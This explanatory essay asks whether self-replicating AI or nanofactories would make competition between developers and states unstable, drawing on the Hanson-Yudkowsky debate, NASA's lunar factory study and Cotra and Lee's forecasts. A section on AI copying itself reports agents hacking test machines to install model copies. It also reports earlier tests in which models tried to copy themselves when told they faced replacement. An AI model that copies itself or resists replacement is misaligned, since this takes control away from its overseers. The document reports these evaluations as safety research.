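# Whether self-replicating AI systems make competition between developers unstable

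## The claim and what "unstable" means

A self-replicating system makes working copies of itself. Bacteria do this, but factories so far do not. Since the 1990s, some writers have argued that a machine or an AI system able to copy itself, and to supply most of what copying requires, would make competition between its owners unstable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, stated the argument in a very general form in a blog post on 27 November 2008: "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable." The post is now a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

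Yudkowsky uses "optimizer" to mean anything that searches for ways to reach a goal, whether a company, a state's weapons programme or an AI. An optimizer becomes self-swallowing as it takes over work that others used to do for it, first its manufacturing and later its research. Yudkowsky expected this to cause trouble because an improvement made in-house can speed up the next one, with no outside supplier to wait for. He claimed that a world of such competitors would need stronger stabilising forces than the present world has to be equally stable, not that it would inevitably be unstable.

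### What a supply chain is

A supply chain is the work other people must do before a product can exist. Google designs its own AI chips but relies on others to make them. Cotra and Lee point out in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC remains the bottleneck even for companies that design their own chips. TSMC in turn needs silicon wafers, which are made from very pure quartz dug from a few specialised mines. It also needs lithography machines to etch the wafers, buildings to house the machines and power stations to run them. Clara Collier, who chaired their conversation, found it hard to separate the chip supply chain from the rest of the economy.

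Much of what passes along the chain is unwritten know-how. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, one of the two speakers, described workers in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind.

This dependence on suppliers and workers keeps competitors close in capability. Two AI companies that buy from the same chipmaker will find it hard to get far ahead of each other in hardware, and either would stall if deliveries stopped. The argument about instability concerns what happens when a competitor no longer needs outside chipmakers, mining companies or human workers.

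### Two technologies that recur in the argument

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products by using machines to position molecules. A nanofactory would take a data file and some common chemicals and assemble a finished object from very small parts, with atomic precision. It could also build another nanofactory. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the proposal, calculated that such equipment could double a stock of production machinery in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the subject, found no scientific consensus on whether such equipment can be built. The US National Academy of Sciences had reported no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them for prediction, and Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature.

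A brain emulation (also "upload" or "em") is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only matches outward behaviour. A language model trained on somebody's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or say that it had none. Building an emulation requires recordings of the living brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a model that combines the two and controls a real or simulated body.

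Researchers working on brain emulation have got as far as small animals. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. After a later wave of fly demonstrations, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that a human emulation will probably arrive within the next few decades, but not within the next few years. Emulation matters to competition because an emulated engineer would be a file, and anyone with enough computers could run a thousand copies.

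### From nanotechnology to AI-run industry

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) described "assemblers", tiny self-copying machines that, rather like bacteria, could live off the materials around them. Drexler later preferred factories the size of a refrigerator. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) of the University of Maryland argued that two roughly equal powers with self-replicating production would each feel pressure to begin a military build-up before the other did. Gubrud's abstract put "any military production system fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence" in the same class, so the application to AI is about as old as the military argument.

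The main objection came soon after. Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001) argued that futurists expect far too much self-sufficiency, because the worldwide division of labour made people rich and they will be slow to give it up. In IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Mike Treder worried that countries able to provide for themselves have less reason to stay on good terms with others.

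The 2008 debate combined these ideas. Hanson opened it on 12 November by asking what could persuade an investor to back "UberTool", an imaginary company that improves its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. Yudkowsky's post two weeks later discussed nanofactories, then emulated researchers who improve their own software. The book prints Hanson's essay on autarky directly after that post.

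The discussion has since shifted from nanofactories to AI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The term means AI systems that, together with the chips, power, factories and robots they need, could keep multiplying even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years. Cotra's concern is that AI systems might take over, rather than that their owners might compete. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo connects such systems to rivalry in an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says the pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would be enormous, because whoever had one first would gain unprecedented economic and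 military advantages.

### Four meanings of "unstable"

Yudkowsky's post shifts between several meanings of "unstable", which refer to different events with different causes. In one passage a small improvement compounds, in another a laboratory result sets off a military crisis, and in a third someone gains the means to dominate the world.

One meaning of "unstable" is that a small lead widens by itself. Suppose two countries each have a stock of factories that doubles every year, and one country started a year earlier. The leader has twice as many factories as the follower. Ten years later, the gap in numbers is about a thousand times larger, but the leader still has exactly twice as many. The ratio grows only if being ahead itself makes growth faster, for instance because a larger stock supports better research into factories. A shorter doubling time makes a given head start worth more.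 If the stocks doubled every month, the same one-year start would leave the leader with about four thousand times as many factories as the follower, but that ratio would also stay constant. Rapid self-replication alone therefore does not make the ratio grow over time.

"Unstable" can also mean that each side gains by speeding up. Cold War strategists used the term arms-race stability for the opposite condition, in which no side gains much by building up faster than its rival. Gubrud calls a race stable if the rival will match any extra effort and the balance of power does not depend on small differences in position, and unstable if a surge in numbers or quality brings a real advantage. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, adds that besides being expensive, rounds of action and reaction can end in deployments that make a first strike more attractive. In nuclear missile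 defence, Chyba notes, American interceptors could look to China like a means of stopping the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. A government that sees them that way has reason to build more missiles, which gives the other side reason to build more interceptors.

Competition can also be unstable because each side gains by striking first. Crisis stability means that no side would gain much by striking first in a crisis. Chyba defines it for nuclear weapons and requires that a stable situation also withstand false alarms and breakdowns of command. Gubrud's wider definition includes mobilisation or the seizure of territory, which suits a technology whose weapons need not be nuclear. The standard example is a missile that carries several warheads, each with its own target. If the missile is in a silo, an enemy has a reason to strike first, because one or two warheads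 can destroy many. That reason disappears if the missile is on a submarine the enemy cannot find, although Chyba allows that it may still feed fears of an overwhelming attack. A weapon's effect on crisis stability therefore depends partly on where its owner puts it. Similarly, the effect of a self-replicating factory in a crisis would depend on whether a rival could find and destroy it in time, as well as on how fast it multiplies.

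A state may also strike first when there is no crisis. In a preventive attack, it strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Here, a rival's widening lead would directly create that motive.

Finally, the number of independent competitors may tend to fall to one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end state a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. It could arise through conquest or voluntary union. Hanson observed in the debate that history offers cases for and against this tendency. The present form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry left a much smaller gap between winners and the rest. Hanson attributed the smaller gap mainly to information leaking more easily. In this sense, "unstable" describes the competition, not its outcome, which could last a very long time.

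### How the meanings come apart

Two rival states can have a stable arms race and still be dangerously unstable in a crisis. For example, each might have 100 silo missiles with ten warheads apiece, and both might keep a treaty against building more. Neither has a lead to widen, and neither can gain by speeding up. But if two warheads are enough to destroy a silo, an attacker could fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 on the other side and still have 80 left. These figures are invented, but Chyba describes the same exchange of one or two warheads for many. Both states will continue to exist as long as neither attacks.

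Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, is a contrasting example from finance. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that it had sustained a higher rate of return than the economy at large and had grown mostly by compound interest. A lead like that widens by itself, in ratio as well as in amount. But nobody stands to gain by attacking Berkshire before it attacks them, and it has not taken over the other investors.

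The four meanings also fit some competitors better than others. Companies race, but striking first has only loose counterparts in business, such as sabotage or a lawsuit. A government can also break up a firm that wins too much, and Hanson and Yudkowsky both counted antitrust action among the limits on how far one competitor pulls ahead. States have no comparable authority above them. How well the meanings fit AI agents that copy themselves would depend a good deal on how firmly people controlled the agents and the computers they run on.

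### The premises

Self-replication leads to the strongest conclusion, dominance by one competitor, only with the help of several further premises. Weaker conclusions can survive without some of them. Gubrud doubted that any nation would ever gain a large one-sided advantage and expected an arms race all the same, because each would fear that another might. For dominance itself, four things have to hold:

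- People can build systems that copy themselves and supply nearly all of their own inputs. Lee gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI never reaches full self-sufficiency.
- Such systems make small leads large, either because the leader grows faster or because doubling is so quick that a short head start is worth a great deal. Hanson's case for trade bears on this premise as well as on the first, since a competitor that stops trading may also grow more slowly.
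- The leader can turn its lead into power over its rivals. Yudkowsky warned that replicating machines alone would not do it, because their owner would still need weapons, or surveillance, or some other means to govern, and all of these take design work.
- The rivals cannot agree to avoid the outcome. Gubrud thought that arms control with verification could in principle keep the peace, at the price of more cooperation and restraint than states have ever shown.

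## How self-sufficient a system can be, and where AI stands

Writers on AI use "self-replication" to describe tasks ranging from copying a file to running a whole industry without people. These tasks vary widely in difficulty and in how much the system still needs from outside.

| Level | What the system does | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Copying software | Duplicates its own files and starts them running | A suitable computer, with power and a network |
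| Obtaining computers | Also gets the money and machine time that its copies use | Data centres, chipmakers, power companies and the people who run them |
| Making most of its own parts | Builds most of the machinery for another factory like itself | The parts it cannot make, and usually people to supervise and repair |
| Self-sufficient industry | Runs, repairs and multiplies its own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots | Raw materials, energy and a tolerable environment |

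Even a self-sufficient industry needs something from its surroundings. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that no known organism builds itself from nothing. People, for example, need certain amino acids from food, and a virus needs its host's machinery to copy itself. In the argument about competition, a self-sufficient industry is one that needs no human workers or outside suppliers, though it may still use ore and sunlight.

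An AI model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, so it can be copied easily and exactly. Training a successor is much harder. Hintze got very small language models, with at most about 1.2 million weights, to reproduce by writing out a short program that trained the next model. Five of nine leading models could write a working program of this kind. But training a successor on the output of one of the smallest ordinary language models took days of computing, and the successor acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that this route is not technically or economically feasible for large models for now.

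### Closure and its arithmetic

A system needs certain things to copy itself, and closure is the share of them that it makes or gathers on its own. Yudkowsky noted in the 2008 post that a machine might make 25, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still lack one expensive computer chip. He took this as a reason to think a race might stay close.

The value of partial closure follows from a short calculation. Call closure *c*, measured by weight. Every ton of new machinery then needs 1 − *c* tons of bought-in parts. If suppliers deliver *S* tons of parts a year and no more, the yearly output *Y* has to satisfy (1 − *c*)*Y* = *S*, which gives

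*Y* = *S* / (1 − *c*).

A workshop that imports all its parts turns ten tons of them into ten tons of machinery. If it makes 90 percent of its parts by weight, known as 90 percent closure, ten tons of imports support 100 tons of machinery. At 99 percent closure they support 1,000 tons, because output per ton of imports grows tenfold each time the imported share falls to a tenth of what it was.

A fixed supply of parts prevents runaway growth in these cases. Output stays level because any new factory would run short of the same parts as the old ones. The stock of machinery grows steadily until machines wear out as fast as new ones are made. If machines last ten years, the stock from the factory that makes 100 tons a year will level off at 1,000 tons. The limit set by suppliers disappears only at full closure. Every addition to the stock can then speed up the next, until ore, land or energy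 runs short.

In practice the supply of parts is seldom fixed. A company can sell some of its output and use the money to buy more parts, so its stock can grow exponentially whether closure is 90 percent or 20 percent. Ordinary businesses grow this way. But the company's suppliers have to expand along with it, so its growth depends on theirs.

Percentages by weight can also mislead, because the scarcest bought-in part limits the number of copies, however high the closure. Suppose a robot weighs 60 kilograms and contains one advanced chip of six grams, and its owner can make everything except the chip. Closure is 99.99 percent, and the formula gives a multiplier of ten thousand, which is just the ratio of the robot's weight to the chip's. If the chipmaker delivers 1,000 chips a year, the owner gets 1,000 new robots a year. With the same chip supply, an owner who made only half of each robot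 and could buy unlimited amounts of the other parts would also get 1,000.

### The lunar factory study of 1980

NASA once paid a group of engineers to work out what closure would take. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the organisers of a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara planned to avoid fully self-replicating systems because they were too controversial. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on the subject when he visited in the third week, and four participants formed a separate team to work on it. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes their design, in which a rocket would land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. After a year of unpacking, the seed would use lunar soil and sunlight to make 100 tons of its own machinery a year, so the factory could double in size annually.

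The team divided closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can obtain and shape every material it contains, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can direct the work. The team allowed for a factory without information closure, in which computers or human operators on Earth would guide the machines. Better AI helps most directly with information closure. It can help with matter closure only by designing and operating equipment that people or machines must still build.

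NASA took the study's best-known figure, closure of 90 to 96 percent, from earlier studies of space manufacturing plants that were not meant to replicate. The missing 4 to 10 percent consisted of "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make: microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. By the formula above, closure of 96 percent would let a lunar plant build 25 times the weight of its imports, though it would still depend on Earth for its chips.

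For the self-replicating factory itself, the team calculated only whether lunar soil contained the right chemical elements. It asked how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. Between 2 and 14 kilograms were enough for more than 90 percent closure. Full closure took far more, and the amount depended on the design:

- 45 kilograms for a factory built from 18 elements, the team's own estimate for its design
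- 1,631 kilograms for a mix of 28 elements based on average American consumption
- 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry

The last few percent therefore increased the amount of digging by a factor of 10 to 1,000. NASA suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and ship the rest from Earth. A fully closed factory would also have to use only a few common elements, and it might perform worse than one that imported the most suitable materials.

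A factory with the right elements would still have to be able to make every kind of part in its own machines, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Each part it can't make calls for another machine, which has parts of its own. This list of parts ends if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part; otherwise it never ends. The list does end for the industrial economy as a whole, since existing machines, run by people, make all new machines. The team left open how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. Its minimum size matters for the argument about competition, because no single company could own a system that had to be nearly as large and varied as the world's industry.

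NASA's next leadership did not fund the plan. It would have started with robots that assembled other robots from finished subassemblies such as circuit boards and limb joints. Later robots would have worked from smaller parts and eventually built the machines that make the parts. Industry was already trying something like the first stage. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open, where 100 supervisors would oversee robots making other robots. Robots that assemble robots are thus an old idea, and a manufacturer can use them without coming close to full closure.

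### AI that copies itself between computers

Most of the recent evidence on AI self-replication concerns software. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) tested five leading models on 86 tasks that an AI would need to perform to spread without help. The tasks cover getting resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for a long time. None of the models posed a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving fast. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the tests, says that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that passing all of them would not guarantee that it could.

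Scores then rose quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by the summer of 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on machines and staying there. The institute thought they were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection, and it had no evidence of a model attempting it spontaneously.

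In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a test of the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told AI agents to break into a test computer and set up a working AI there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. When Qwen models were the agents, they copied themselves in up to 33 percent of attempts. In one demonstration, a Qwen model started a chain of three copies on rented machines in different countries,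 with each copy setting up the next. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes to complete, without human help.

The experimenters had made the target computers easy to enter and left them undefended. Each one also already had an expensive AI chip, which most computers on the internet lack. Hintze adds that current large models need so much computing power that it would be easy to detect one spreading covertly. But stronger models have come out since the experiment, and chips and algorithms keep improving, so a low success rate in 2025 is little reassurance about later systems.

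The experiment measured what agents could do when instructed. Air and colleagues cite earlier tests in which some models tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under pressure or told them they faced replacement. Whether that counts as spontaneous depends on how much of the situation the researchers had arranged. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a separate argument that an agent's goals, persistence and access to tools matter more to its danger than its ability to copy itself.

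These results show little about industrial self-sufficiency. Every copy in the Palisade experiment ran on a computer that people had built, powered and connected. An AI that spread to a thousand machines would not add any chips to the world's supply. In NASA's terms, it would have supplied the information for its own copying but none of the matter or energy. An AI that could also earn money would be like an ordinary company, able to pay for parts and labour but dependent on people to provide them.

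Copying software also does not give one developer a new advantage over another, because Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals can already run as many copies of their own models as their chips allow. Unauthorised copying matters more for whether people can keep control of AI systems than for which company gets ahead.

### The milestone that Cotra proposed

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population is at the far end of the scale. In her January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that it might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

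If everyone died, the AI systems would first need robots to maintain and eventually replace the power lines, the generators and the buildings that house the chips. They could begin to multiply by rewriting themselves to fit more copies on the chips they had. Once no more copies would fit, they would need new chips, and would have to run and expand the whole supply chain themselves. To keep growing, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

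The milestone depends on what people install as well as on what AI can do. Even if a model could run a power plant, people might still be running it, and an AI population that depended on those people might fail without them. Cotra expects installation to catch up within about two years of the technology being ready. She argues that AI companies and chipmakers are lightly regulated and like new technology, and that an AI company can take over the work of a supplier that automates too slowly.

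In a later post, Planned Obsolescence introduced a weaker threshold called adequacy, which an industry reaches when its machines can produce anything at all with nobody working there. No major industry has reached it. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but if everyone stopped farming, the harvest would be zero. Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy and might have passed it. She expected chip and power production to follow later, once faster AI research had led to better AI, that AI had learned the physical work, and companies had built enough robots.

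### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee's median estimate of fifty years rests mainly on his doubts about robots. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, he said that today's humanoid robots fall far short of the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He worried even more about durability. A person can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week will not pay for itself. He had seen small delivery robots work well on a university campus, but six years later they were still not everywhere, although their maker had grown. He expects ten to twenty years to pass between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or more affordable robots.

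Cotra thinks the robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs useful, and manufacturers could use production lines they already have. She proposed that once everyone agreed the hardware was good enough, forecasters should extrapolate the production curve, as they do for solar panels. Lee accepted this method for cost and quantity but not for reliability. He pointed to Waymo's self-driving cars, whose software handled about 99 percent of cases ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

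Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. Human labour would then be a vitamin, a small input that the system needs but cannot make itself. By the closure formula, a workforce that did 1 percent of the work could support a hundred times the output it could manage alone, which would transform an economy. But people would still have to be in the right places, such as at a mine in Chile that needs somebody on site, to use Lee's example. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she thinks it plausible that automation could reduce that number to thousands. Lee does not, because so many small tasks are scattered around the world.

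Cotra and Lee also discussed how AI could acquire the know-how that chip workers have never written down. Cotra suggested that companies could train AI on the work itself, because automating it would be profitable, or that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee doubted that automating the work would be profitable. He said chip factories had probably automated most of their routine work already, and replacing the remaining staff would save wages without necessarily producing more chips. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories, since TSMC cannot expand fast enough for the AI companies. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the need for unwritten expertise made them hard to build outside Taiwan.

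Collier asked about the thousands of obscure inputs further up the supply chain that nobody has much reason to automate one by one. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could learn many jobs at once, much as language models learned coding and essay writing together. This is probably the weakest point in her forecast, because it relies on one technology to close nearly every remaining gap. She also allowed that superintelligent AI might skip robots and invent microscopic self-copying machines. Lee thought such a change of approach might take decades.

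Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see curves for the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids built, continued progress in general-purpose robot control, and a map of the AI supply chain that shows which tasks people still do. Lee would look at how many robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He considers humanoids the telling sign, because if factories fill up with specialised machines but few humanoids, people are still doing the awkward tasks that remain. He said a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong.

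### Robots in factories in 2026

Robot numbers have started to rise. Agibot, a robot maker in Shanghai, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Its first factory workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one or two weeks. If shipments doubled every year from 50,000 and no robots wore out, the number in use would pass 100 million in 2036. That would fit Cotra's forecast better than Lee's, but it assumes ten doublings in a row and ignores repair.

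Shipments of humanoid robots can overstate how much useful work the robots do. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports that real industrial use exists but is concentrated at a small number of sites. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots were "not in usage in our factories in a material way". One of the better-documented cases is at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a robot from the company Figure worked ten-hour weekday shifts. BMW Group reported that over ten months the robot positioned sheet metal for welding and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Humanoids are less reliable at precise work. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* records a three-hour trial at the carmaker Xiaomi in which two humanoids fitted nuts with a success rate of 90.2 percent. Xiaomi's chief executive called the robots "interns",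 and failing about one attempt in ten would stop most assembly lines.

In all of these jobs the robots handle parts, and none has to diagnose and repair another machine. Cotra's AI population would need that work done from its first day without people. The evidence so far therefore bears more on how many robots manufacturers can build than on how long an industry could run without people.

But robots are beginning to enter the supply chains that produce robots and AI. Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid to deploy thousands of its humanoid robots on Schaeffler factory floors* reports that the German manufacturer Schaeffler plans to install at least a thousand wheeled humanoids in its plants by 2032 and will supply their maker with actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints. Foxconn is considering humanoids for a plant in Houston that builds Nvidia's AI servers, IIoT World reports. If both plans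 work out, robots will help make robot parts and AI servers, but outside chipmakers will still supply the advanced chips for the robots and servers.

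## Why making everything in-house could turn small leads into large ones

A robot maker that buys its chips can improve its robots only as fast as its chipmaker allows. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a competitor who got rid of limits like this might pull away from the others.

### How improvements compound

One real case in the debate was a team led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, which built computer tools and used them to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought nobody had come closer to UberTool, his imaginary self-improving company. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

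Hanson and Yudkowsky explained the failure differently. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky argued that better software may help such a team write its next program, but the team still has to get its chips from a company like Intel and its power from a utility. Its software doesn't make the chips better or the electricity cheaper.

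A company's improvements therefore speed up later ones only at the stages it controls. Suppose a company takes one month to design a new chip, and an outside factory takes eleven months to get it into production. If better software doubles the speed of design, the cycle shrinks from twelve months to eleven and a half. If the company also ran the factory, and the software doubled the speed of work there too, the cycle would shrink to six months.

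A developer that owns more stages of production also keeps more of the gain from improving them. When an outside chipmaker improves its process, every customer can buy the better chips. Hanson had made a similar point earlier in the debate, when he listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. He wrote that when firms need inputs from each other, a winner's suppliers gain too, so competitors stay closer together. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson did not see why advantages should accumulate more for AI than for a human team with good tools.

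Making everything in-house could also shorten the delay between an idea and its effect. Today a better battery is worth little until somebody builds a factory for it, and rivals can use that time to respond. A competitor whose factories could make anything from a data file would not need to build a new one first, so its rivals would have less time.

None of this guarantees rapid growth. Each improvement has to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement, or the process dies away. Yudkowsky called this average *k*, after the figure physicists use to predict whether a nuclear chain reaction will grow. He doubted that Engelbart's team could have kept *k* above 1 even if it had made its own chips and electricity.

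### The computer, the nanofactory and the battery

Yudkowsky imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950, with its software but without any record of later science. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world. The new owner could use the machine but could not make another, because the factories needed to make its chips did not exist.

A nanofactory sent back with a library of designs would be more dangerous. It could copy itself and then make whatever was in the library, which in Yudkowsky's example included fusion generators and surveillance bacteria. Its owner would have enough factories to take over the world, but might still fail for other reasons.

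In this comparison, the nanofactory's owner has a lead of many decades and a stock of finished designs. Yudkowsky said he did not expect nanotechnology to arrive that way. The example illustrates how much power a self-copying factory adds to an enormous lead, but it is little help in judging a one-week lead.

Yudkowsky's battery example is closer to real competition. Laboratories sometimes announce a battery that is 50 percent better, but most readers never hear of it again because it is too expensive or difficult to manufacture. Yudkowsky imagined the same news in a world where nanofactories could put the battery into production at once. The head of a defence agency learns that all of a rival's weapons will have it within five minutes, and must work out how that changes the balance of power. Defence agencies might face such news as often as laboratories announce better batteries now.

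Five minutes is probably too short. Even at the rate Drexler calculated, a stock of nanofactories would need almost three hours to double, so an army could refit its weapons in minutes only if it already had plenty of idle factories nearby. It might have them at the stage of "over-capacity" that Hanson described in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, when small factories are so cheap that they sit unused most of the time, as home computers do. But the example would work nearly as well with a delay of several days, still much less time than it takes to build a battery factory.

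The advantage from a better battery need not compound, because the battery does not help its owner invent the next one. The danger is that the advantage arrives suddenly. Yudkowsky thought compounding would come from improvements that speed up research itself, such as faster hardware for emulated researchers.

### The arithmetic of leads

If two competitors' stocks of factories grow at the same steady rate and one competitor started earlier, the leader's advantage is

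advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time).

A lead of one week gives the following advantages:

| Doubling time | Leader's stock compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 percent larger |
| One month | 18 percent larger |
| One week | 2 to 1 |
| One day | 128 to 1 |

Nobody knows how quickly an automated industry could double in size. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. A developer with a thirty-day lead would have about 20 times as much industry as its rival if both doubled every week, and about a billion times as much if both doubled every day and the materials lasted.

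At some point materials, land or energy will run short. Suppose each side has its own territory with the same resources, stocks double daily, and one side is a week ahead. The leader fills its territory first and stops growing. The follower is then 1/128 of the leader's size, but it keeps doubling and catches up a week later, unless the leader has used that week to disarm it or take its territory.

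The result is different if both sides draw on the same supply. When it runs out, the leader will have 128 of every 129 parts, or more than 99 percent, and the follower cannot catch up. Hanson also lists this case, in which the first to grab a resource gains a further advantage if grabbing and defending it takes little effort compared with its value. A head start is therefore more likely to last if the scarce resource lies outside everyone's borders, such as on the seabed or the Moon.

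These examples assume that growth does not speed up. Yudkowsky expected it to, once AI did its own research. He observed that computers had improved exponentially while the people designing them thought no faster. He argued that it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve once the computers did the designing.

A simple curve of this kind makes output proportional to 1/(time left), where "time left" counts down to the date on which the formula would give infinite output. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Real output would have to leave the curve before that date, but until then the effect on leads is easy to calculate. If the leader is 30 days ahead and has *d* days left, the follower has *d* + 30 days left, so

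advantage = (*d* + 30) / *d*.

The follower is exactly 30 days behind the leader the whole time. With 300 days left, the leader's output is only 10 percent larger than the follower's. With 30 days left it is twice as large, and with 3 days left it is 11 times as large.

Growth can also slow in percentage terms. If output rises by the same amount every day, a competitor that started 30 days early will have twice its rival's output on its 60th day but only 10 percent more on its 330th. A small percentage lead can therefore widen, hold steady or fade, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next.

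Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI would probably either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady exponential growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He had no measurements to support this. Hanson describes economic history as long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, each faster than the last, which suggests that returns of that strength are less unusual than Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky answered that human brains had stayed the same throughout those periods.

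Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the same arithmetic to states. If growth accelerated for long enough, the leading country could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output. It would then have a decisive advantage without having attacked anyone. Forethought concludes that the leading country in AI could do this, but only if it tried hard. Forethought does not address whether other countries would go to war to prevent it.

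### Partial replication, weapons and debugging

Yudkowsky raised several objections to his own argument. He imagined a hundred groups working on self-replicating nanotechnology, with one succeeding a week before the rest. Robert Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead might seem more than enough.

But self-replication comes in degrees, as the arithmetic of closure shows. If twenty-five countries race and share some of their results, none of them suddenly becomes the sole owner of the technology. When the leading country's machines still need prepared chemicals to copy themselves, other countries are already building some machines on assembly lines. By the time the leader's machines can copy themselves from whatever materials are nearby, many other countries have machines that copy themselves from prepared chemicals. Throughout,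 the countries with nuclear missiles keep them, and crude nanotechnology would not be much protection against them.

Hanson accepted that the first commercial or military power to achieve self-reproduction could suddenly gain a large cost advantage, which would be destabilising. The size of that advantage depends on how much machines cost to make just beforehand. If partial replication has already cut the cost of a machine from $100,000 to $10,000 in every country, the first country to complete the process can save at most another $10,000 per machine. It could have saved nearly ten times as much if its rivals had still been building machines in the old way.

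This objection has limits. If the leader's cost fell to $1,000, the leader could still get ten times as many machines as a rival with the same budget. The supply of the missing part would also still limit the rival's output, but not the leader's. Gradual progress is therefore more reassuring if the last parts are easy to buy than if everyone is waiting for one scarce component, as AI companies now wait for advanced chips.

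Yudkowsky also distrusted the reassuring story because it depends on many details, any of which could turn out wrong. Still, he was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive smoothly enough for no state to gain a sudden advantage. His main reason was that nanotechnology is hard to design.

A country with replicators but no designs for new weapons would have to create them, unless someone had already published complete, tested plans. Yudkowsky compared this with software, where programmers control every bit in a computer and can copy a program at almost no cost, yet it takes millions of them to make programs do what people want. He found Drexler's engineering assumptions properly cautious except on debugging. Drexler had assumed that a faulty part fails immediately, visibly and without side effects, which is optimistic given how hard software bugs are to find.

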